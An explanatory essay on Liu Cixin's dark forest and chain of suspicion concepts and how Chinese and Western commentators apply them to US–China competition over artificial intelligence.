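# The dark forest and the chain of suspicion as metaphors for US–China AI rivalry

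## What do "dark forest" and "chain of suspicion" mean in Liu Cixin's novels?

"Dark forest" and "chain of suspicion" are phrases from a trilogy of science fiction novels by the Chinese writer Liu Cixin. Liu pictures the universe as a dark forest of hidden, armed hunters who shoot any other hunter they find. The chain of suspicion (猜疑链) is the endless series of doubts that leads them to shoot, in which A doubts B's intentions, doubts what B thinks of A's, doubts what B thinks A thinks of B's, and so on. Writers in both Chinese and English have since used the phrases to describe mistrust between the United States and China, including over artificial intelligence.

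The US and China are home to most of the companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. The two countries compete to build better models first, to secure the chips and electricity needed to train them, and to use AI for military and commercial purposes. The US government began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Each government worries about what the other would do with a clear lead.

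Liu's trilogy, *Remembrance of Earth's Past*, began as a serial in 2006 and ended with its third novel in 2010. The plot starts with Ye Wenjie, an astrophysicist who despairs of humanity and reveals Earth's position to the inhabitants of Trisolaris, a planet about four light years away whose three suns keep wrecking its civilization. The Trisolarans launch an invasion fleet that will need about four hundred years to arrive. Ahead of it they send particles that can spy on everything people say or write but cannot read minds. The United Nations therefore appoints four people to devise defence plans in their heads without telling anyone. One of them is Luo Ji, an unambitious astronomer turned sociologist. He is the only one of the four the Trisolarans want dead, because of a conversation he once had with Ye.

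### From two axioms to the dark forest

Liu (2015), in *The Dark Forest, Prologue*, sets that conversation at a graveside. Ye suggests that Luo Ji take up "cosmic sociology", the study of a society whose members are whole civilizations. Nobody can run surveys or experiments on such a society, so the subject would have to be deduced from a few axioms, like Euclid's geometry. Ye thinks this is feasible because the stars are so far away that the chaotic details inside each civilization disappear, and each one can be treated as a point.

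Ye Wenjie's first axiom is that survival is "the primary need of civilization". Her second is that civilization "continuously grows and expands" while the total matter in the universe stays constant. She tells Luo Ji he will need two more concepts, chains of suspicion and the technological explosion, but says she has no time to explain them, so he works them out alone. Some two hundred years later, after hibernation, he explains the whole argument to his friend Shi Qiang, a former policeman.

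changkun's *Dark Forest Theory*, a formal reconstruction with computer-checked proofs, states the first axiom as a strict ranking in which a civilization prefers any outcome where it survives to any where it does not, so no gain from trade or learning can make up for extinction. The second axiom supplies the motive for conflict. As Discover's *China's Dark Forest Answer to Star Wars Optimism* explains, civilizations that keep growing on a fixed stock of matter must eventually compete for it.

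The axioms alone don't lead to a dark forest, because two civilizations could satisfy both and still live in peace. changkun gives four ways this could happen: each might be able to reliably check the other's goodwill, some higher power might punish treaty-breakers, attacks might nearly always fail, or the two might deal with each other so often that cheating today would hurt them too much later. The axioms establish a pressure towards conflict, but the rest of the argument depends on the concepts that Ye left unexplained.

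Luo Ji begins the chain of suspicion by setting the bar for goodwill very low. A benevolent civilization, in his sense, is merely one that doesn't set out to attack and wipe out others. Zhang (2024), in *The ‘Three-Body Problem’, the Imperative of Survival*, an essay on the trilogy's political uses, lays out the levels of doubt that follow:

1. A cannot tell whether B is benevolent or malicious.
2. A cannot tell whether B takes A to be benevolent or malicious.
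3. A cannot tell whether B thinks that A takes B to be benevolent or malicious.

The list of doubts has no end, and the trouble starts at the second level. Suppose A learns that B is benevolent. A is still not safe, because a benevolent B that mistakes A for a killer has a reason to shoot first to protect itself. Students of nuclear war knew this worry long before Liu, and Thomas Schelling called it "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack". Suppose A then learns that B trusts it. A still has to wonder whether B knows that the trust is mutual, or whether B expects A to shoot out of fear. Two harmless civilizations can end up attacking each other, as two predators would. According to the study guide SuperSummary, the core of Luo Ji's explanation is that the chain pushes benevolent and malicious civilizations alike to eliminate others.

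The chain of suspicion can only start between minds that can hide their thoughts. Liu shows this in the same prologue, where the Trisolarans turn out to have visible thoughts, so "think" and "say" are synonyms for them. Mike Evans, a human who has sided with them, tells them a story about a wolf that dresses up as a grandmother and talks some children into opening the door. They cannot follow it, because they assume that talking to the children would reveal what the wolf wanted. Once they grasp that humans can think one thing and say another, they tell Evans that they are afraid of humans and break off contact, according to LitCharts' *Communication, Cooperation, and Fear Theme Analysis*. Presumably Trisolarans had little cause to suspect one another, and their suspicion begins when they meet a species that can lie.

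In the novels, even a powerful civilization has reason to fear a weak one, because a "technological explosion", a sudden leap in technology, could make the weak one deadly. Luo Ji cites human history as evidence. Life on Earth is billions of years old and civilization is about five thousand years old, but modern technology took only three hundred years to develop. A message to a star 150 light years away and the reply would also take three hundred years in transit, so a planet of farmers that received the message could have nuclear weapons by the time its reply arrived. Luo Ji adds that the message itself might set off the leap.

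In changkun's version, capability grows exponentially, with a random element, in much less time than one exchange of messages takes. No present lead is safe if the random jumps can be arbitrarily large. But if they have an upper limit, a civilization that starts far enough behind never catches up in that time, and the stronger one can safely leave it alone. The argument therefore depends on explosions of practically unlimited size. It also depends on a premise changkun states explicitly, that a civilization which becomes able to destroy another also becomes willing to.

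Suppose one civilization has found another. If it makes contact, it reveals its own existence and starts a chain of suspicion. If it keeps quiet, the other may leap ahead and find it anyway. Luo Ji concludes that the only remaining option is to destroy the other civilization. In his best-known speech, which LitCharts reprints, he compares the universe to a dark forest where every civilization is an armed hunter moving silently. If the hunter finds other life, "there's only one thing he can do: open fire and eliminate them." The speech explicitly includes infants among the targets, which makes sense only because of the technological explosion. Luo Ji says the surviving civilizations are keeping quiet, and he offers this as an answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why a universe with so many planets shows no sign of other life.

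The conclusion has two halves, hiding and shooting, and they are not equally well supported. The case for hiding is a short calculation. Let *d* be the extra chance of detection that comes with broadcasting, *e* the extra chance of destruction once detected, and *M* the loss from extinction. Set against these the benefits of contact, *B*, and the cost of staying hidden, *C*. In a simplified form of changkun's result, hiding is better whenever

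*d* × *e* × *M* > *B* + *C*.

If broadcasting raises the chance of detection by ten percentage points, and detection raises the chance of destruction by one, hiding is the better choice as soon as extinction is more than a thousand times as bad as *B* and *C* together. The first axiom more or less guarantees that. A few hostile civilizations are enough to make *e* greater than zero, so hiding would still be the better choice even if most of the universe were friendly. Justifying an attack requires more assumptions, above all that a strike will usually succeed.

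Luo Ji tests his theory once. He broadcasts the position of a star about fifty light years from Earth, tells the officials supervising him that he has cast a "spell" on it, and goes into hibernation. When he wakes, news arrives that something has destroyed the star, and the characters take his theory as proven. The experiment shows that at least one civilization attacks coordinates it receives, which is enough to justify hiding. It provides little evidence about whether every civilization would attack, or whether attacking was wise.

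### The exception for Earth, and the dark battle

In the same talk with Shi Qiang, Luo Ji says that this kind of chain of suspicion isn't seen on Earth because humans are a single species, have similar cultures, live in one interdependent ecosystem, and are separated by short distances. In those conditions, he says, the chain extends only a level or two before communication resolves it. In space it can grow very long, and the killing happens before communication can resolve it.

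Luo Ji doesn't explain how each reason works, but it isn't hard to guess. A common species and similar cultures make the other side's mind easier to read. A shared ecosystem means that each side would damage its own home by wrecking the other's. Short distances let the two sides exchange a question and answer in seconds, too little time for either side's technology to change much. He claims only that on Earth talking stops the regress of doubt early, not that nations trust each other or avoid war.

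The novel contains a hard case for this among humans. A single Trisolaran probe annihilates Earth's space fleet, and five warships, each carrying about two thousand people, escape into deep space. The crews can never go home, so they form a small society they call Starship Earth. Zhang recounts that the commanders then realize that attacking the other ships would give their own crew the best chance of survival, and that none of them can know what the others intend. Zhang Beihai, the officer in control of the ship *Natural Selection*, is unlocking his warheads, a few seconds from firing, when another ship's missiles reach him. Liu's characters call this fight the dark battle.

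Three of the four reasons still applied to the crews, who belonged to one species, came from the same culture and were close enough to talk. But they had lost the ecosystem. Each ship had only the supplies it carried and would never get more, so another crew's death became a gain. The crews also had no government left to answer to, a condition Luo Ji doesn't mention in his list. The battle suggests that kinship and easy conversation cannot stop the chain by themselves once people no longer depend on each other to live. Because Liu invented the battle, it is evidence about his theory, not about how real crews would behave. But it does show that the ecosystem matters most of the four reasons in the novels, and it is also the one that retellings are most likely to drop.

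### Peace by threat of broadcast

Luo Ji saves Earth by threatening the invaders with the dark forest. He tells the Trisolarans that if they attack, he will broadcast their planet's position to the universe. Some hunter will then destroy it, and probably Earth too, because Earth is so close. This is mutually assured destruction carried out by a third party. The Trisolarans turn their fleet aside and agree to help humans advance their technology.

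LitCharts reads this ending as a case for dialogue, because once the two sides can talk, they reach an arrangement that eases their fear without removing it. The last pages of the second novel give this reading some support. The Trisolarans speculate that seeds of love may exist elsewhere in the universe, and Luo Ji speaks of a dream that sunlight will one day reach the dark forest. But the talks began after Luo Ji had a weapon to threaten the Trisolarans with, and in the third novel the peace ends when that threat does.

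That threat depends on one person, the Swordholder, who has sole authority to send the broadcast. Zhang describes how the Trisolarans study the character of each holder or candidate and estimate a "degree of deterrence", roughly the likelihood that the person would send it. Luo Ji scores about 90 per cent. To succeed him, the public chooses Cheng Xin, an engineer who scores 10, over Thomas Wade, a ruthless figure who scores 100. The Trisolarans attack as soon as she takes over, and she does not send the broadcast. A human ship far out in space then sends it. An unknown civilization destroys Trisolaris, and a later strike destroys the solar system.

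The episode is supposed to illustrate the chain of suspicion, but it fits awkwardly with the theory's claim that no civilization can determine another's intentions. After years of observing humans with spying particles, the Trisolarans judge Luo Ji and Cheng Xin accurately enough to risk their species' survival on that judgment, and they are right about her. Deterrence could not have worked if intentions were completely opaque, because a threat restrains only someone who believes it. Close observation does reduce uncertainty about intentions in the novels, but the Trisolarans use it to decide when to attack.

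### The author's view, and the security dilemma

In a 2014 essay on the trilogy, Liu called its setting the worst of all possible universes and said he wrote about it in the hope that people would strive for the best of all possible Earths. He does think some of the theory's caution is warranted in reality. In his postscript to the English edition of the first novel, he advises readers to assume the worst about anyone beyond the solar system. Like Luo Ji, he makes an exception for relations on Earth, and in the same passage he asks readers to show other people the kindness they tend to feel towards the stars, building trust between nations.

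*AI points to the future of Earth's civilization* (Chen, 2026) reports that Liu called AI a philosophical other, comparable to aliens in the universe. Liu said that if AI surpasses humans while humans stay as they are, AI becomes the alien and survival becomes the first question. Other people have applied the dark forest to two governments that are both building AI, which is a different use of the idea.

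Those who do so are usually thinking of a more familiar concept, the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. For example, a country places missiles along its border to discourage invasion. Its neighbour can't be sure that the missiles are only for defence, so it buys missiles too, and the first country takes the purchase as proof that it was right to worry. Both countries only wanted to be left alone, but they end up poorer and more vulnerable.

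Zhang calls the dark forest a more extreme version of the security dilemma and sees in it the outlook of neorealism, a school of international relations theory which holds that states behave as they do because no authority stands above them, regardless of their internal politics. Luo Ji says much the same of civilizations, "They're all identical." States in a security dilemma, however, know where their rivals are, keep embassies in each other's capitals, and can arm, bargain or wait. Luo Ji's hunters must avoid all contact and kill whatever they find, because the distances and the possible gaps in power are so vast that a single misjudgment would be fatal.

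## How do Chinese writers apply these ideas to the United States and AI?

Chinese readers were using the trilogy to talk about the United States before AI became central to the rivalry. Zhang describes a 2020 thread on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, that asked why humans in the third novel chose Cheng Xin as Swordholder. The most upvoted answers all compare Earth to China and Trisolaris to the United States. One, from the official account of the Communist Youth League, the Communist Party's youth organization, received more than 80,000 votes.

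Users in the thread liken Luo Ji's deterrence to Mao Zedong's thinking about nuclear weapons. They suggest that people stopped appreciating Luo Ji because Trisolaran culture had won them over. They call this "peaceful evolution", the Party's term for a Western strategy of undermining communist governments through ideas and influence instead of war. An answer with more than 15,000 upvotes mocks Chinese liberals who look up to the United States by describing humans who came to see the Trisolarans as the "beacon of civilisation" and decided that dictators had made up the warning that "the will of the Trisolarans to destroy us will never die". The warning is Mao's line about imperialists with the name changed.

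These answers have little to do with the chain of suspicion. Luo Ji's hunters shoot because they cannot tell a friend from an enemy, but the Zhihu writers are sure what the enemy wants and blame their fellow citizens for failing to see it. Better information might reduce doubt, but people who are certain that the other side wants to destroy them have little reason to seek it. The part of the plot the writers borrow also differs from the dark forest, because its two powers know each other's location and talk to each other. In the novels the Trisolarans had already sent an invasion fleet, so anyone who casts the United States as Trisolaris has assumed American hostility from the start.

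The vote counts measure how much readers of one thread liked an answer, on a site that Zhang says is popular with techno-nationalists. Some voters were probably enjoying a clever joke about a book they loved, and Zhang admits that the comments can be entertaining. The Youth League's answer shows that an official body was willing to make the comparison for a young audience, but not that anyone in government bases policy on it.

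### The industrial party

These techno-nationalists are known online as the "industrial party" (工业党), a current of opinion, not an organization. Zhang describes them as technological determinists with a social Darwinist worldview, in which advanced countries permanently threaten the survival of backward ones. They have contempt for anything they consider sentimental, idealistic or moralistic.

The third novel suits the industrial party well. In the years before Cheng Xin replaces Luo Ji, people begin to take peace for granted and to worry about how much power one man holds, and Liu describes their society as "feminised". The lesson in the popular Zhihu answers is that a nation should never take peace for granted, always put military strength first, and watch for an enemy with better technology and a seductive culture. Someone who believed this might well want China to race in AI, since the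 industrial party most fears falling behind in technology. But this is an inference, because Zhang's examples are not about AI.

Chinese writers often aim these ideas at targets within China. Zhang finds that nationalists call Cheng Xin a *baizuo* ("white left", an insult for progressive liberals) and a *shengmu* ("holy mother", for people they think too compassionate), and use her to argue that moral scruples get everyone killed. A columnist on the portal Sohu presents her as a satire of feminists and LGBTQ+ activists. A Zhihu columnist with some 100,000 followers applies the story to Norway, casting Norwegian politicians as Cheng Xin and the far-right mass murderer Anders Behring Breivik as Thomas Wade, the ruthless candidate whom the public passed over. Social media users repeat Wade's best-known line, that losing our bestial nature means losing everything, as a self-evident truth.

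Zhang gives reasons both for and against thinking that these readers have misunderstood the books. She thinks Liu would probably be disturbed by the far-right uses, and says the trilogy does not endorse totalitarianism. But she also quotes him criticizing Cheng Xin as someone who cares only about "the peace of her own conscience", and argues that his plot keeps rewarding ruthlessness and punishing humane choices.

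Part of the novels' plot supports the opposite lesson. When humans first learn of the invasion, they militarize, exhaust their resources, damage the environment and slide into authoritarian rule, and the population collapses. Revolutions then bring in governments that put humane life ahead of survival, and both culture and technology flourish. Zhang notes that one might expect a critique of emergency politics at this point. Instead, a single Trisolaran probe destroys the fleet that this freer society has built, so the books work as a warning against an arms race only up to that chapter.

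Chinese critics have objected to the trilogy and its political uses for years. Zhang cites Xu (2019) and a commentator called Cicero by the Sea (2022) among those who find social Darwinist, misogynistic and totalitarian tendencies in the trilogy and worry about how techno-nationalists use it. Zhang herself objects that the story forces a choice between morality and survival, under a threat so total that it leaves politics nothing to decide. Her objection applies with some force to the Zhihu thread. If the United States is Trisolaris, a Chinese citizen who asks whether a particular weapon makes China safer has already taken Cheng Xin's side. Separately, changkun challenges the derivation, finding that the two axioms do not by themselves produce a dark forest.

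Zhang also warns against treating any of this as uniquely Chinese. Neorealism, which the dark forest closely resembles, is an American theory, and American conservatives use the threat from China against their domestic opponents in much the same way.

### Popular writing about AI

Few published Chinese essays, newspaper articles or journal papers apply the dark forest or the chain of suspicion to AI competition with the United States, though such comparisons may well be more common in comment threads and chat groups.

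Chinese writers who apply the trilogy to AI tend to focus on the relationship between people and machines. Liu, for example, has remarked that AI could become the alien. In a blog post titled *The Paradox of Wall-Facers and Transparent Minds in the LLM Era*, Ou (2026), the researcher behind the formal reconstruction of the theory, connects large language models with the Wallfacers, the four people who must keep their defence plans in their heads, and with the Trisolarans' visible thoughts. The comparison does not involve the United States or China.

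*AI暗潮* (2026), or "AI undercurrents", by a popular essayist writing under the name Zhe Kongkong, opens with a story from the Cuban missile crisis about two armed powers misreading each other. The business and technology site Huxiu republished the essay from a WeChat account in July. In the story, American destroyers are dropping small depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface in 1962. The submarine has lost radio contact with Moscow, and the captain decides that war has begun and orders the crew to fire a nuclear torpedo. In Zhe's dramatized telling, the launch needs three signatures, and the political officer has already given his. The third man, Vasily Arkhipov, refuses. He says the Americans would have sunk them days ago if they had wanted to, so the explosions must be a signal to surface.

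The captain's situation is close to the one Luo Ji describes, with an armed stranger overhead, no way to talk, and a fear that waiting would be fatal. Arkhipov escaped it by inferring the Americans' intentions from what they had done so far, a record that a hunter in Liu's forest doesn't have. Zhe goes on to argue that AI is another technology dangerous enough to need containing, that nuclear weapons are the only such technology humans have managed to contain, and that the great powers must therefore control AI together. The essay reaches this conclusion despite containing plenty of national rivalry, including a warning to readers not to believe flattering claims that China has already overtaken the United States in research.

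Other writing in the commercial press is less dramatic. *America and China's Two-Track AI Race*, a December 2025 commentary from the business news outlet Caixin, keeps the word "race" but puts the two countries on different tracks, in a contest between two forms of modernity, governance systems and industrial models. Luo Ji, by contrast, thinks civilizations' internal differences don't affect how they treat each other.

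Chinese editors can also be wary of metaphors that foreigners apply to China. In October 2026 the policy outlet IPP Review translated an American essay from *Foreign Affairs* by Niall Ferguson, Lisa Klaassen and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, that compares the United States and China to rival AI empires. Huxiu ran the translation as *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026), with a note in which the editors wrote that calling China an "empire" reflects a Western cultural background and ideological bias. They still recommended the essay as a guide to what Western countries might do next.

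### State media

The state broadcaster, CCTV, also draws on the Cuban missile crisis in *中美AI “拐点”？* ("A Turning Point for US–China AI?", 2026). The programme followed the September summit in Washington, where the two governments agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. It compares this channel to the "red telephone", the Moscow–Washington hotline that opened in 1963 after the crisis showed how long it took the two leaders to reach each other. A member of the Kennedy family recalls that Robert Kennedy's last lesson from the crisis was the importance of putting yourself in the other country's position.

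That is the same mental exercise as the second level of the chain of suspicion. In the novels it only makes matters worse, but Kennedy took it as a reason to avoid frightening the other side.

As an example of what could go wrong, CCTV reports, citing CNN, that an American intelligence analyst's chatbot misidentified a merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material, and that US forces were preparing to board the ship when an officer rechecked the report. The danger in that incident did not depend on anyone having hostile intentions. The programme also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, who says that no country wants AI to take over and that rivals can cooperate to prevent it, as the Cold War powers did to prevent nuclear war.

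The usual phrase in state newspapers is "benign competition" (良性竞争). Lü, in *在良性竞争中共同拓展AI边界*, a commentary for the opinion site of the nationalist newspaper *Global Times*, describes American and Chinese approaches to AI as complementary. In his account, American companies mostly keep their models closed and pursue general capabilities, while Chinese ones combine open and closed models and put more effort into applications, and together they keep raising the limit of what everyone can achieve. But he says American policymakers who want tighter chip controls are stuck in "zero-sum thinking" (零和思维) and want the United States to dominate alone.

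In *前沿大模型差距仅2.7%!中美AI竞争已并跑*, Shen and Dong (2026), two researchers at Renmin University's Chongyang Institute, write that a country's success in seizing the opportunities of AI will directly determine its place in future global competition. Their article appeared in the state-run *China Daily* on 18 August. According to the headline of the Chinese version, the gap between the best models has shrunk to 2.7 per cent. A member of the industrial party could agree with all of that, but Shen and Dong conclude that China and the United States should compete benignly and cooperate more, which they say would serve the fundamental interests of both peoples.

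Chinese state media accuse Americans of "zero-sum thinking", which may help to explain why the dark forest is missing from this kind of writing. An official commentator who told readers that the world was a dark forest would be adopting the outlook that state media criticize in Washington. The Youth League could get away with it on Zhihu, where the subject was supposedly a novel.

### Scholars

Zhang discusses a 2016 academic paper on the trilogy by the legal scholar Chen Qi, who borrows Francis Fukuyama's idea of the "last man", someone too comfortable to strive for anything, to describe the society that chose Cheng Xin. Chen argues that this society's belief in "universal values" led to the end of human civilization. The industrial party draws the same lesson in less academic language, but Chen was writing about the novels, years before the present contest over AI.

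Scholars who study the AI rivalry itself mostly discuss metaphors from Western history and political science. *超越“修昔底德陷阱”*, by Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, responds to the "Thucydides trap", the theory that a rising power and an established one tend to end up at war. Cai accepts that AI sharpens the struggle for power but proposes "symbiotic competition" (共生性竞争), in which rivals also depend on each other. Xiao's *Beyond the AI Race* objects to the language of a race. Neither Cai's abstract nor the opening of Xiao's essay mentions Liu's dark forest.

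In *跨越核技术类比陷阱*, a journal article on "the trap of the nuclear analogy", Su and Jia (2025) criticize the nuclear comparison that appeals to CCTV and Zhe. They identify two mistakes. The first is to assume that AI and nuclear weapons must work alike because both are disruptive technologies, when they differ in their technical properties and in how they affect security. The second is to picture the United States and China as a new Cold War pair, which oversimplifies the world and leaves out everyone else. This second criticism applies equally to comparing the two countries to Earth and Trisolaris.

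In *超越二元论*, published in the same issue, Qi (2025) doubts that one description could fit the whole relationship. He sorts AI relations between countries by how large a risk is and how easily people can identify it. Military systems, critical infrastructure and sensitive data tend to carry higher risks than commercial and social applications. Technical faults are fairly easy to identify, unlike slow, indirect effects. These two scales give him four kinds of relationship: regulation and prevention, joint development, competitive confrontation, and cautious isolation. Two governments can therefore have several of these relationships at once. Qi adds that governments may disagree about how large a risk is, leaving one keener to cooperate than the other and making friction more likely. This source of trouble is milder and more ordinary than Luo Ji's because it requires only a disagreement about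 a technology, not a fear of extermination.

The academic work closest to Liu's logic is about weapons. In *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击*, Ding and Jiang (2025) examine how the United States' adoption of military AI affects strategic stability. This includes crisis stability, which means neither side is tempted to strike first in a confrontation, and arms-race stability, which means neither feels pushed to keep building weapons. They argue that American military AI could provoke a pre-emptive nuclear strike, set off an arms race and make each side's arsenal harder for the other to see. They advise China to greatly strengthen its own AI-enabled forces, promote global rules for military AI, and look for common ground with Washington. An American strategist could use the first recommendation to justify more American military AI, which is an example of the security dilemma.

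Most of these scholars recommend some mix of competition and dialogue, in varying proportions. Lu and Cai (2025), in *特朗普2.0时期中美人工智能博弈的新阶段*, think the rivalry has sharpened under Donald Trump's second administration but still see considerable room for cooperation on AI safety, technical standards and preventing the spread of intelligent weapons. *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, June 2026), a collection from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, includes an essay by Sun Chenghao on how the two countries can make the "cake" of AI cooperation bigger. That image contradicts Ye Wenjie's second axiom, under which one side's gains must eventually come at the other's expense.

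In *China's AI Strategy*, Di Dongsheng puts more weight on competing. His metaphor is Mao's strategy of "encircling the cities from the countryside", in which the Communists built up support in rural areas before taking the cities. He wants China to use subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI. This plan for winning a rivalry depends on third countries that can be persuaded, which have no equivalent in Liu's dark forest.

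Writers in this literature rarely treat American intentions as a mystery. In *与美国AI竞争，中国遇到哪些困难？* (2026), an interview with the news site Guancha, Cai says that the last three US administrations differed in their methods but agreed that China is America's most important strategic competitor in AI. She says the restrictions targeted individual companies such as Huawei under Trump, then expanded under Joe Biden to cover the whole process of building frontier AI. Her evidence is public policy, so people who dispute her reading can argue about export rules and dates, which the hunters in the dark forest cannot do.

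The closest academic concept to the chain of suspicion is probably "strategic suspicion" (战略怀疑), which Hou (2023), in *中美涉台问题的战略怀疑与威慑不平衡*, uses to explain why deterrence over Taiwan has not settled into a stable balance. Each government doubts the other's commitments, so each adds to its threats and weapons. The paper is about Taiwan, not AI, and the suspicion it describes grew out of particular episodes in which one side believed, sometimes wrongly, that the other had deceived it. Liu's civilizations, by contrast, would suspect each other even if they had never met. If Hou is right, some of the mistrust over Taiwan rests on misunderstandings that the two governments could still correct.

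## How do Western writers apply them?

Western writers seldom apply Liu's argument to AI rivalry either. The most direct attempt is Chris Riley's essay *The Dark Forest of AI Cooperation*, published in the newsletter *AxR Lab Updates* on 26 July 2026. Xi Jinping had just spoken at an AI conference in Shanghai, and 29 countries had joined a new China-led body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The Chinese company Moonshot had released Kimi K3, which was nearly as good as the best American models and far cheaper, and promised to publish its weights.

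Riley thinks everyone would be better off if countries shared open weights and safety tools and stopped hoarding chips and rare earths. The essay rewrites Liu's two axioms and two concepts as a "dark model theory" to explain why countries probably won't share, even though copying a model takes nothing from the country that made it.

| Liu's novels | Riley's version |
|---|---|
| Survival is a civilization's primary need. | Security is a state's primary need. |
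| Civilizations keep growing, but the total matter in the universe is constant. | Security depends, or people think it depends, on ever more capable AI, and the key inputs are rivalrous: what one country uses, another can't. |
| Chains of suspicion | Even a country inclined to share finds it hard to share with one that won't share back. |
| Technological explosion | Many people believe that AI will eventually improve itself better than humans can improve it. |

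Suppose one country shares its best AI, and another takes it, improves it and keeps the improvements to itself. Ordinarily the first country would lose some of its advantage and could try to catch up. But if AI might soon start improving itself, a small lead could turn into one that nobody can close. Riley is sceptical that this kind of AI will arrive, but argues that merely believing it might gives governments reason to keep their best technology to themselves, and even to undermine a rival's efforts to develop its own.

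Each substitution changes Liu's argument. Unlike survival, security comes in degrees, and governments regularly trade some of it for other things, as when they let their companies buy essential parts from a rival. A state that puts security first may still find some cooperation worth the risk.

Luo Ji fears that a technological explosion will let a weak civilization suddenly overtake a strong one, but the governments Riley describes fear that it will let whoever gets ahead stay ahead. A country in second place would worry most about never catching up, while the leader would worry about being overtaken.

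Western writers change the chain of suspicion the most. They turn Liu's regress of doubts into a worry that one side will share its work and the other won't, which could exist even between two countries that understood each other perfectly. This worry is easier to resolve, because anyone can see whether a company has published its weights, although it's harder to tell whether the company has kept back a better model. In July 2026, a Chinese company was about to give away a frontier model without waiting for American companies to do the same. A company that is slightly behind may lose less by publishing its model and gain more users.

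Riley argues that governments are already trying to hold each other back, citing American accusations that Moonshot built Kimi K3 through "distillation attacks" on Anthropic's model Fable, meaning that it trained Kimi K3 on Fable's answers. This is weak support for the theory, because a government might make the same complaint about any company it suspected of copying, whether or not it feared for national security.

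### An exception for conscious machines

Riley makes an exception for research into whether machines could be conscious. A country that recognized a machine as conscious would have to treat its welfare as morally important, which would limit what the state could do with it. No country gains much by answering the question first, so Riley thinks rivals could study it together and agree in advance on how to measure consciousness and what to do if a machine has it.

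The essay cites two precedents. CERN, the European physics laboratory, could bring countries together because its founding document ruled out military work and committed it to making its results public. ITER, an experimental fusion project, includes China, the United States, Russia, the European Union, India, Japan and South Korea. But ITER fits Riley's explanation poorly, because working fusion power would be very valuable to any country. It suggests that rivals can cooperate even on a useful technology, and that the long wait for its benefits may matter more than how useful it is.

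Riley also admits that some countries might refuse to recognize conscious machines to avoid the burden of doing so. Each government would then prefer to let its rival recognize them first. Riley replies that countries built human rights institutions despite knowing that some governments would ignore them. That is a reasonable case for starting the research, but it leaves open whether a state would give up useful machines while its rival kept using them.

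Two months after the essay appeared, Washington and Beijing agreed to set up their channel for communicating about AI incidents. The agreement suggests that the two governments have something to gain by working together on subjects besides machine consciousness. It doesn't refute Riley, whose doubts were mainly about sharing powerful technology.

### Distrust between two political systems

In *Are Beijing and Washington testing the dark forest hypothesis?*, international affairs analyst Jersey Lee looks for the source of the suspicion in domestic politics. Lee works in China as a journalist and in "track two" diplomacy, unofficial talks between people outside government. The article, prompted by a television adaptation of the trilogy, appeared on the website of the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. It is about US–China relations in general, not AI.

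Lee writes that China's leaders believe the United States wants to contain their country and perhaps to bring down its government through a "colour revolution", a popular uprising encouraged from abroad. Lee thinks they have some grounds for this. The United States has helped to unseat adversaries and even allies, and American campaign groups would probably support an uprising in China even if their government stayed out of it. Only a radical change in America's ideology and view of itself could remove the fear.

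Americans distrust China for a different reason. Chinese leaders say repeatedly that they don't seek hegemony, but they discuss policy behind closed doors, so Americans can't tell whether they mean it. China also professes a commitment to territorial integrity but refused to act against Russia for violating another country's territory, which made Americans trust its leaders less. Lee says China could remove the doubt only by letting the United States wiretap its leaders or by reforming its political system on an unprecedented scale.

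Lee then adds the second level of the chain of suspicion. If each government understands the other, it knows that the other has good reason to distrust it, and this makes it even more suspicious. Lee keeps more of Liu's regress than Riley does, but traces it to the internal differences that Liu leaves out. He argues that the distrust will last as long as "America remains America, and China remains China."

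This explanation fits the history poorly. Henry Kissinger made his secret visit to Beijing in 1971, when Mao was still in power, and the two countries grew closer for about 45 years afterward. Their political systems were at least as different in 1971 as they are now. That difference may explain why some distrust always remains, but the growth in distrust must have another cause, such as China's increased power or the loss of the Soviet Union as a common enemy.

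Lee ends with a hope drawn from the trilogy, where the only survivors are people who have left to settle elsewhere in the galaxy. Lee suggests that the United States and China might put their excess energies into exploring space and using its resources, instead of a feud that can end only in mutual destruction. That would at least address Ye Wenjie's second axiom, since two countries with more resources have less to fight over. Lee concedes that resources must run out eventually, but answers with John Maynard Keynes's remark that in the long run we are all dead. But the two countries are also rivals in space, so turning their efforts there would not by itself make them partners.

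### Liu as a guide to China

Some Western writers treat the novels as evidence of how Chinese people think. Whitman Cobb (2021), in the American military journal *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, reads the trilogy for insight into China's people and culture. Law & Liberty's *China’s Three-Body Problem—and Ours* describes Chinese science fiction as an expression of the country's ambition for technological supremacy.

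Niall Ferguson, a historian at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, has used the novels in several such ways. In *China's Three-Body Problem* (2019), he declared that "Trisolaris is China", with the three suns standing for China's rulers, intellectuals and masses, and predicted that China's present stability would give way to chaos. This reverses the roles in the Zhihu thread. In his 2020 essay *From COVID War to Cold War*, he compared the first novel's plot to the pandemic, writing that China had caused a threat to the world and now wanted the credit for ending it.

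Ferguson applied the dark forest to US–China relations in a July 2020 Bloomberg column, *America and China Are Entering the Dark Forest*. He quotes Luo Ji's speech about the hunters, calls it "intergalactic Darwinism", and says it offers an insight into "how Xi's China thinks". He notes that Chinese technology companies revere Liu, and that Wang Huning, one of Xi's closest advisers, has officially endorsed him. Ferguson concludes that the United States has no choice about whether to have a cold war, because China has already declared one. He welcomes it, partly because it has pushed Americans into a serious effort to stay ahead in AI.

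The novel is poor evidence for this because Liu published it in 2008, four years before Xi became the party's leader, and it presents a character's theory about aliens, not a statement of foreign policy. Officials who promote Liu may simply be proud of a world-famous novelist.

Ferguson's own account of Xi also conflicts with the metaphor. He says that Xi dropped Deng Xiaoping's advice to hide China's ambitions because he no longer saw any need to hide them. But everyone in Liu's forest must hide, so a leader who thought like Luo Ji would have followed Deng's advice more strictly than ever.

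The column's better evidence is what Chinese officials and scholars have said. When Ferguson asked the Chinese head of a major international institution why no Chinese delegates disputed his talk of a new cold war, the man replied, "Because I agree with you!" But he could agree that a cold war exists without agreeing that China started it. Yao Yang, an economist at Peking University whom Ferguson also quotes, said that a new cold war had to some degree begun, and blamed Western politicians.

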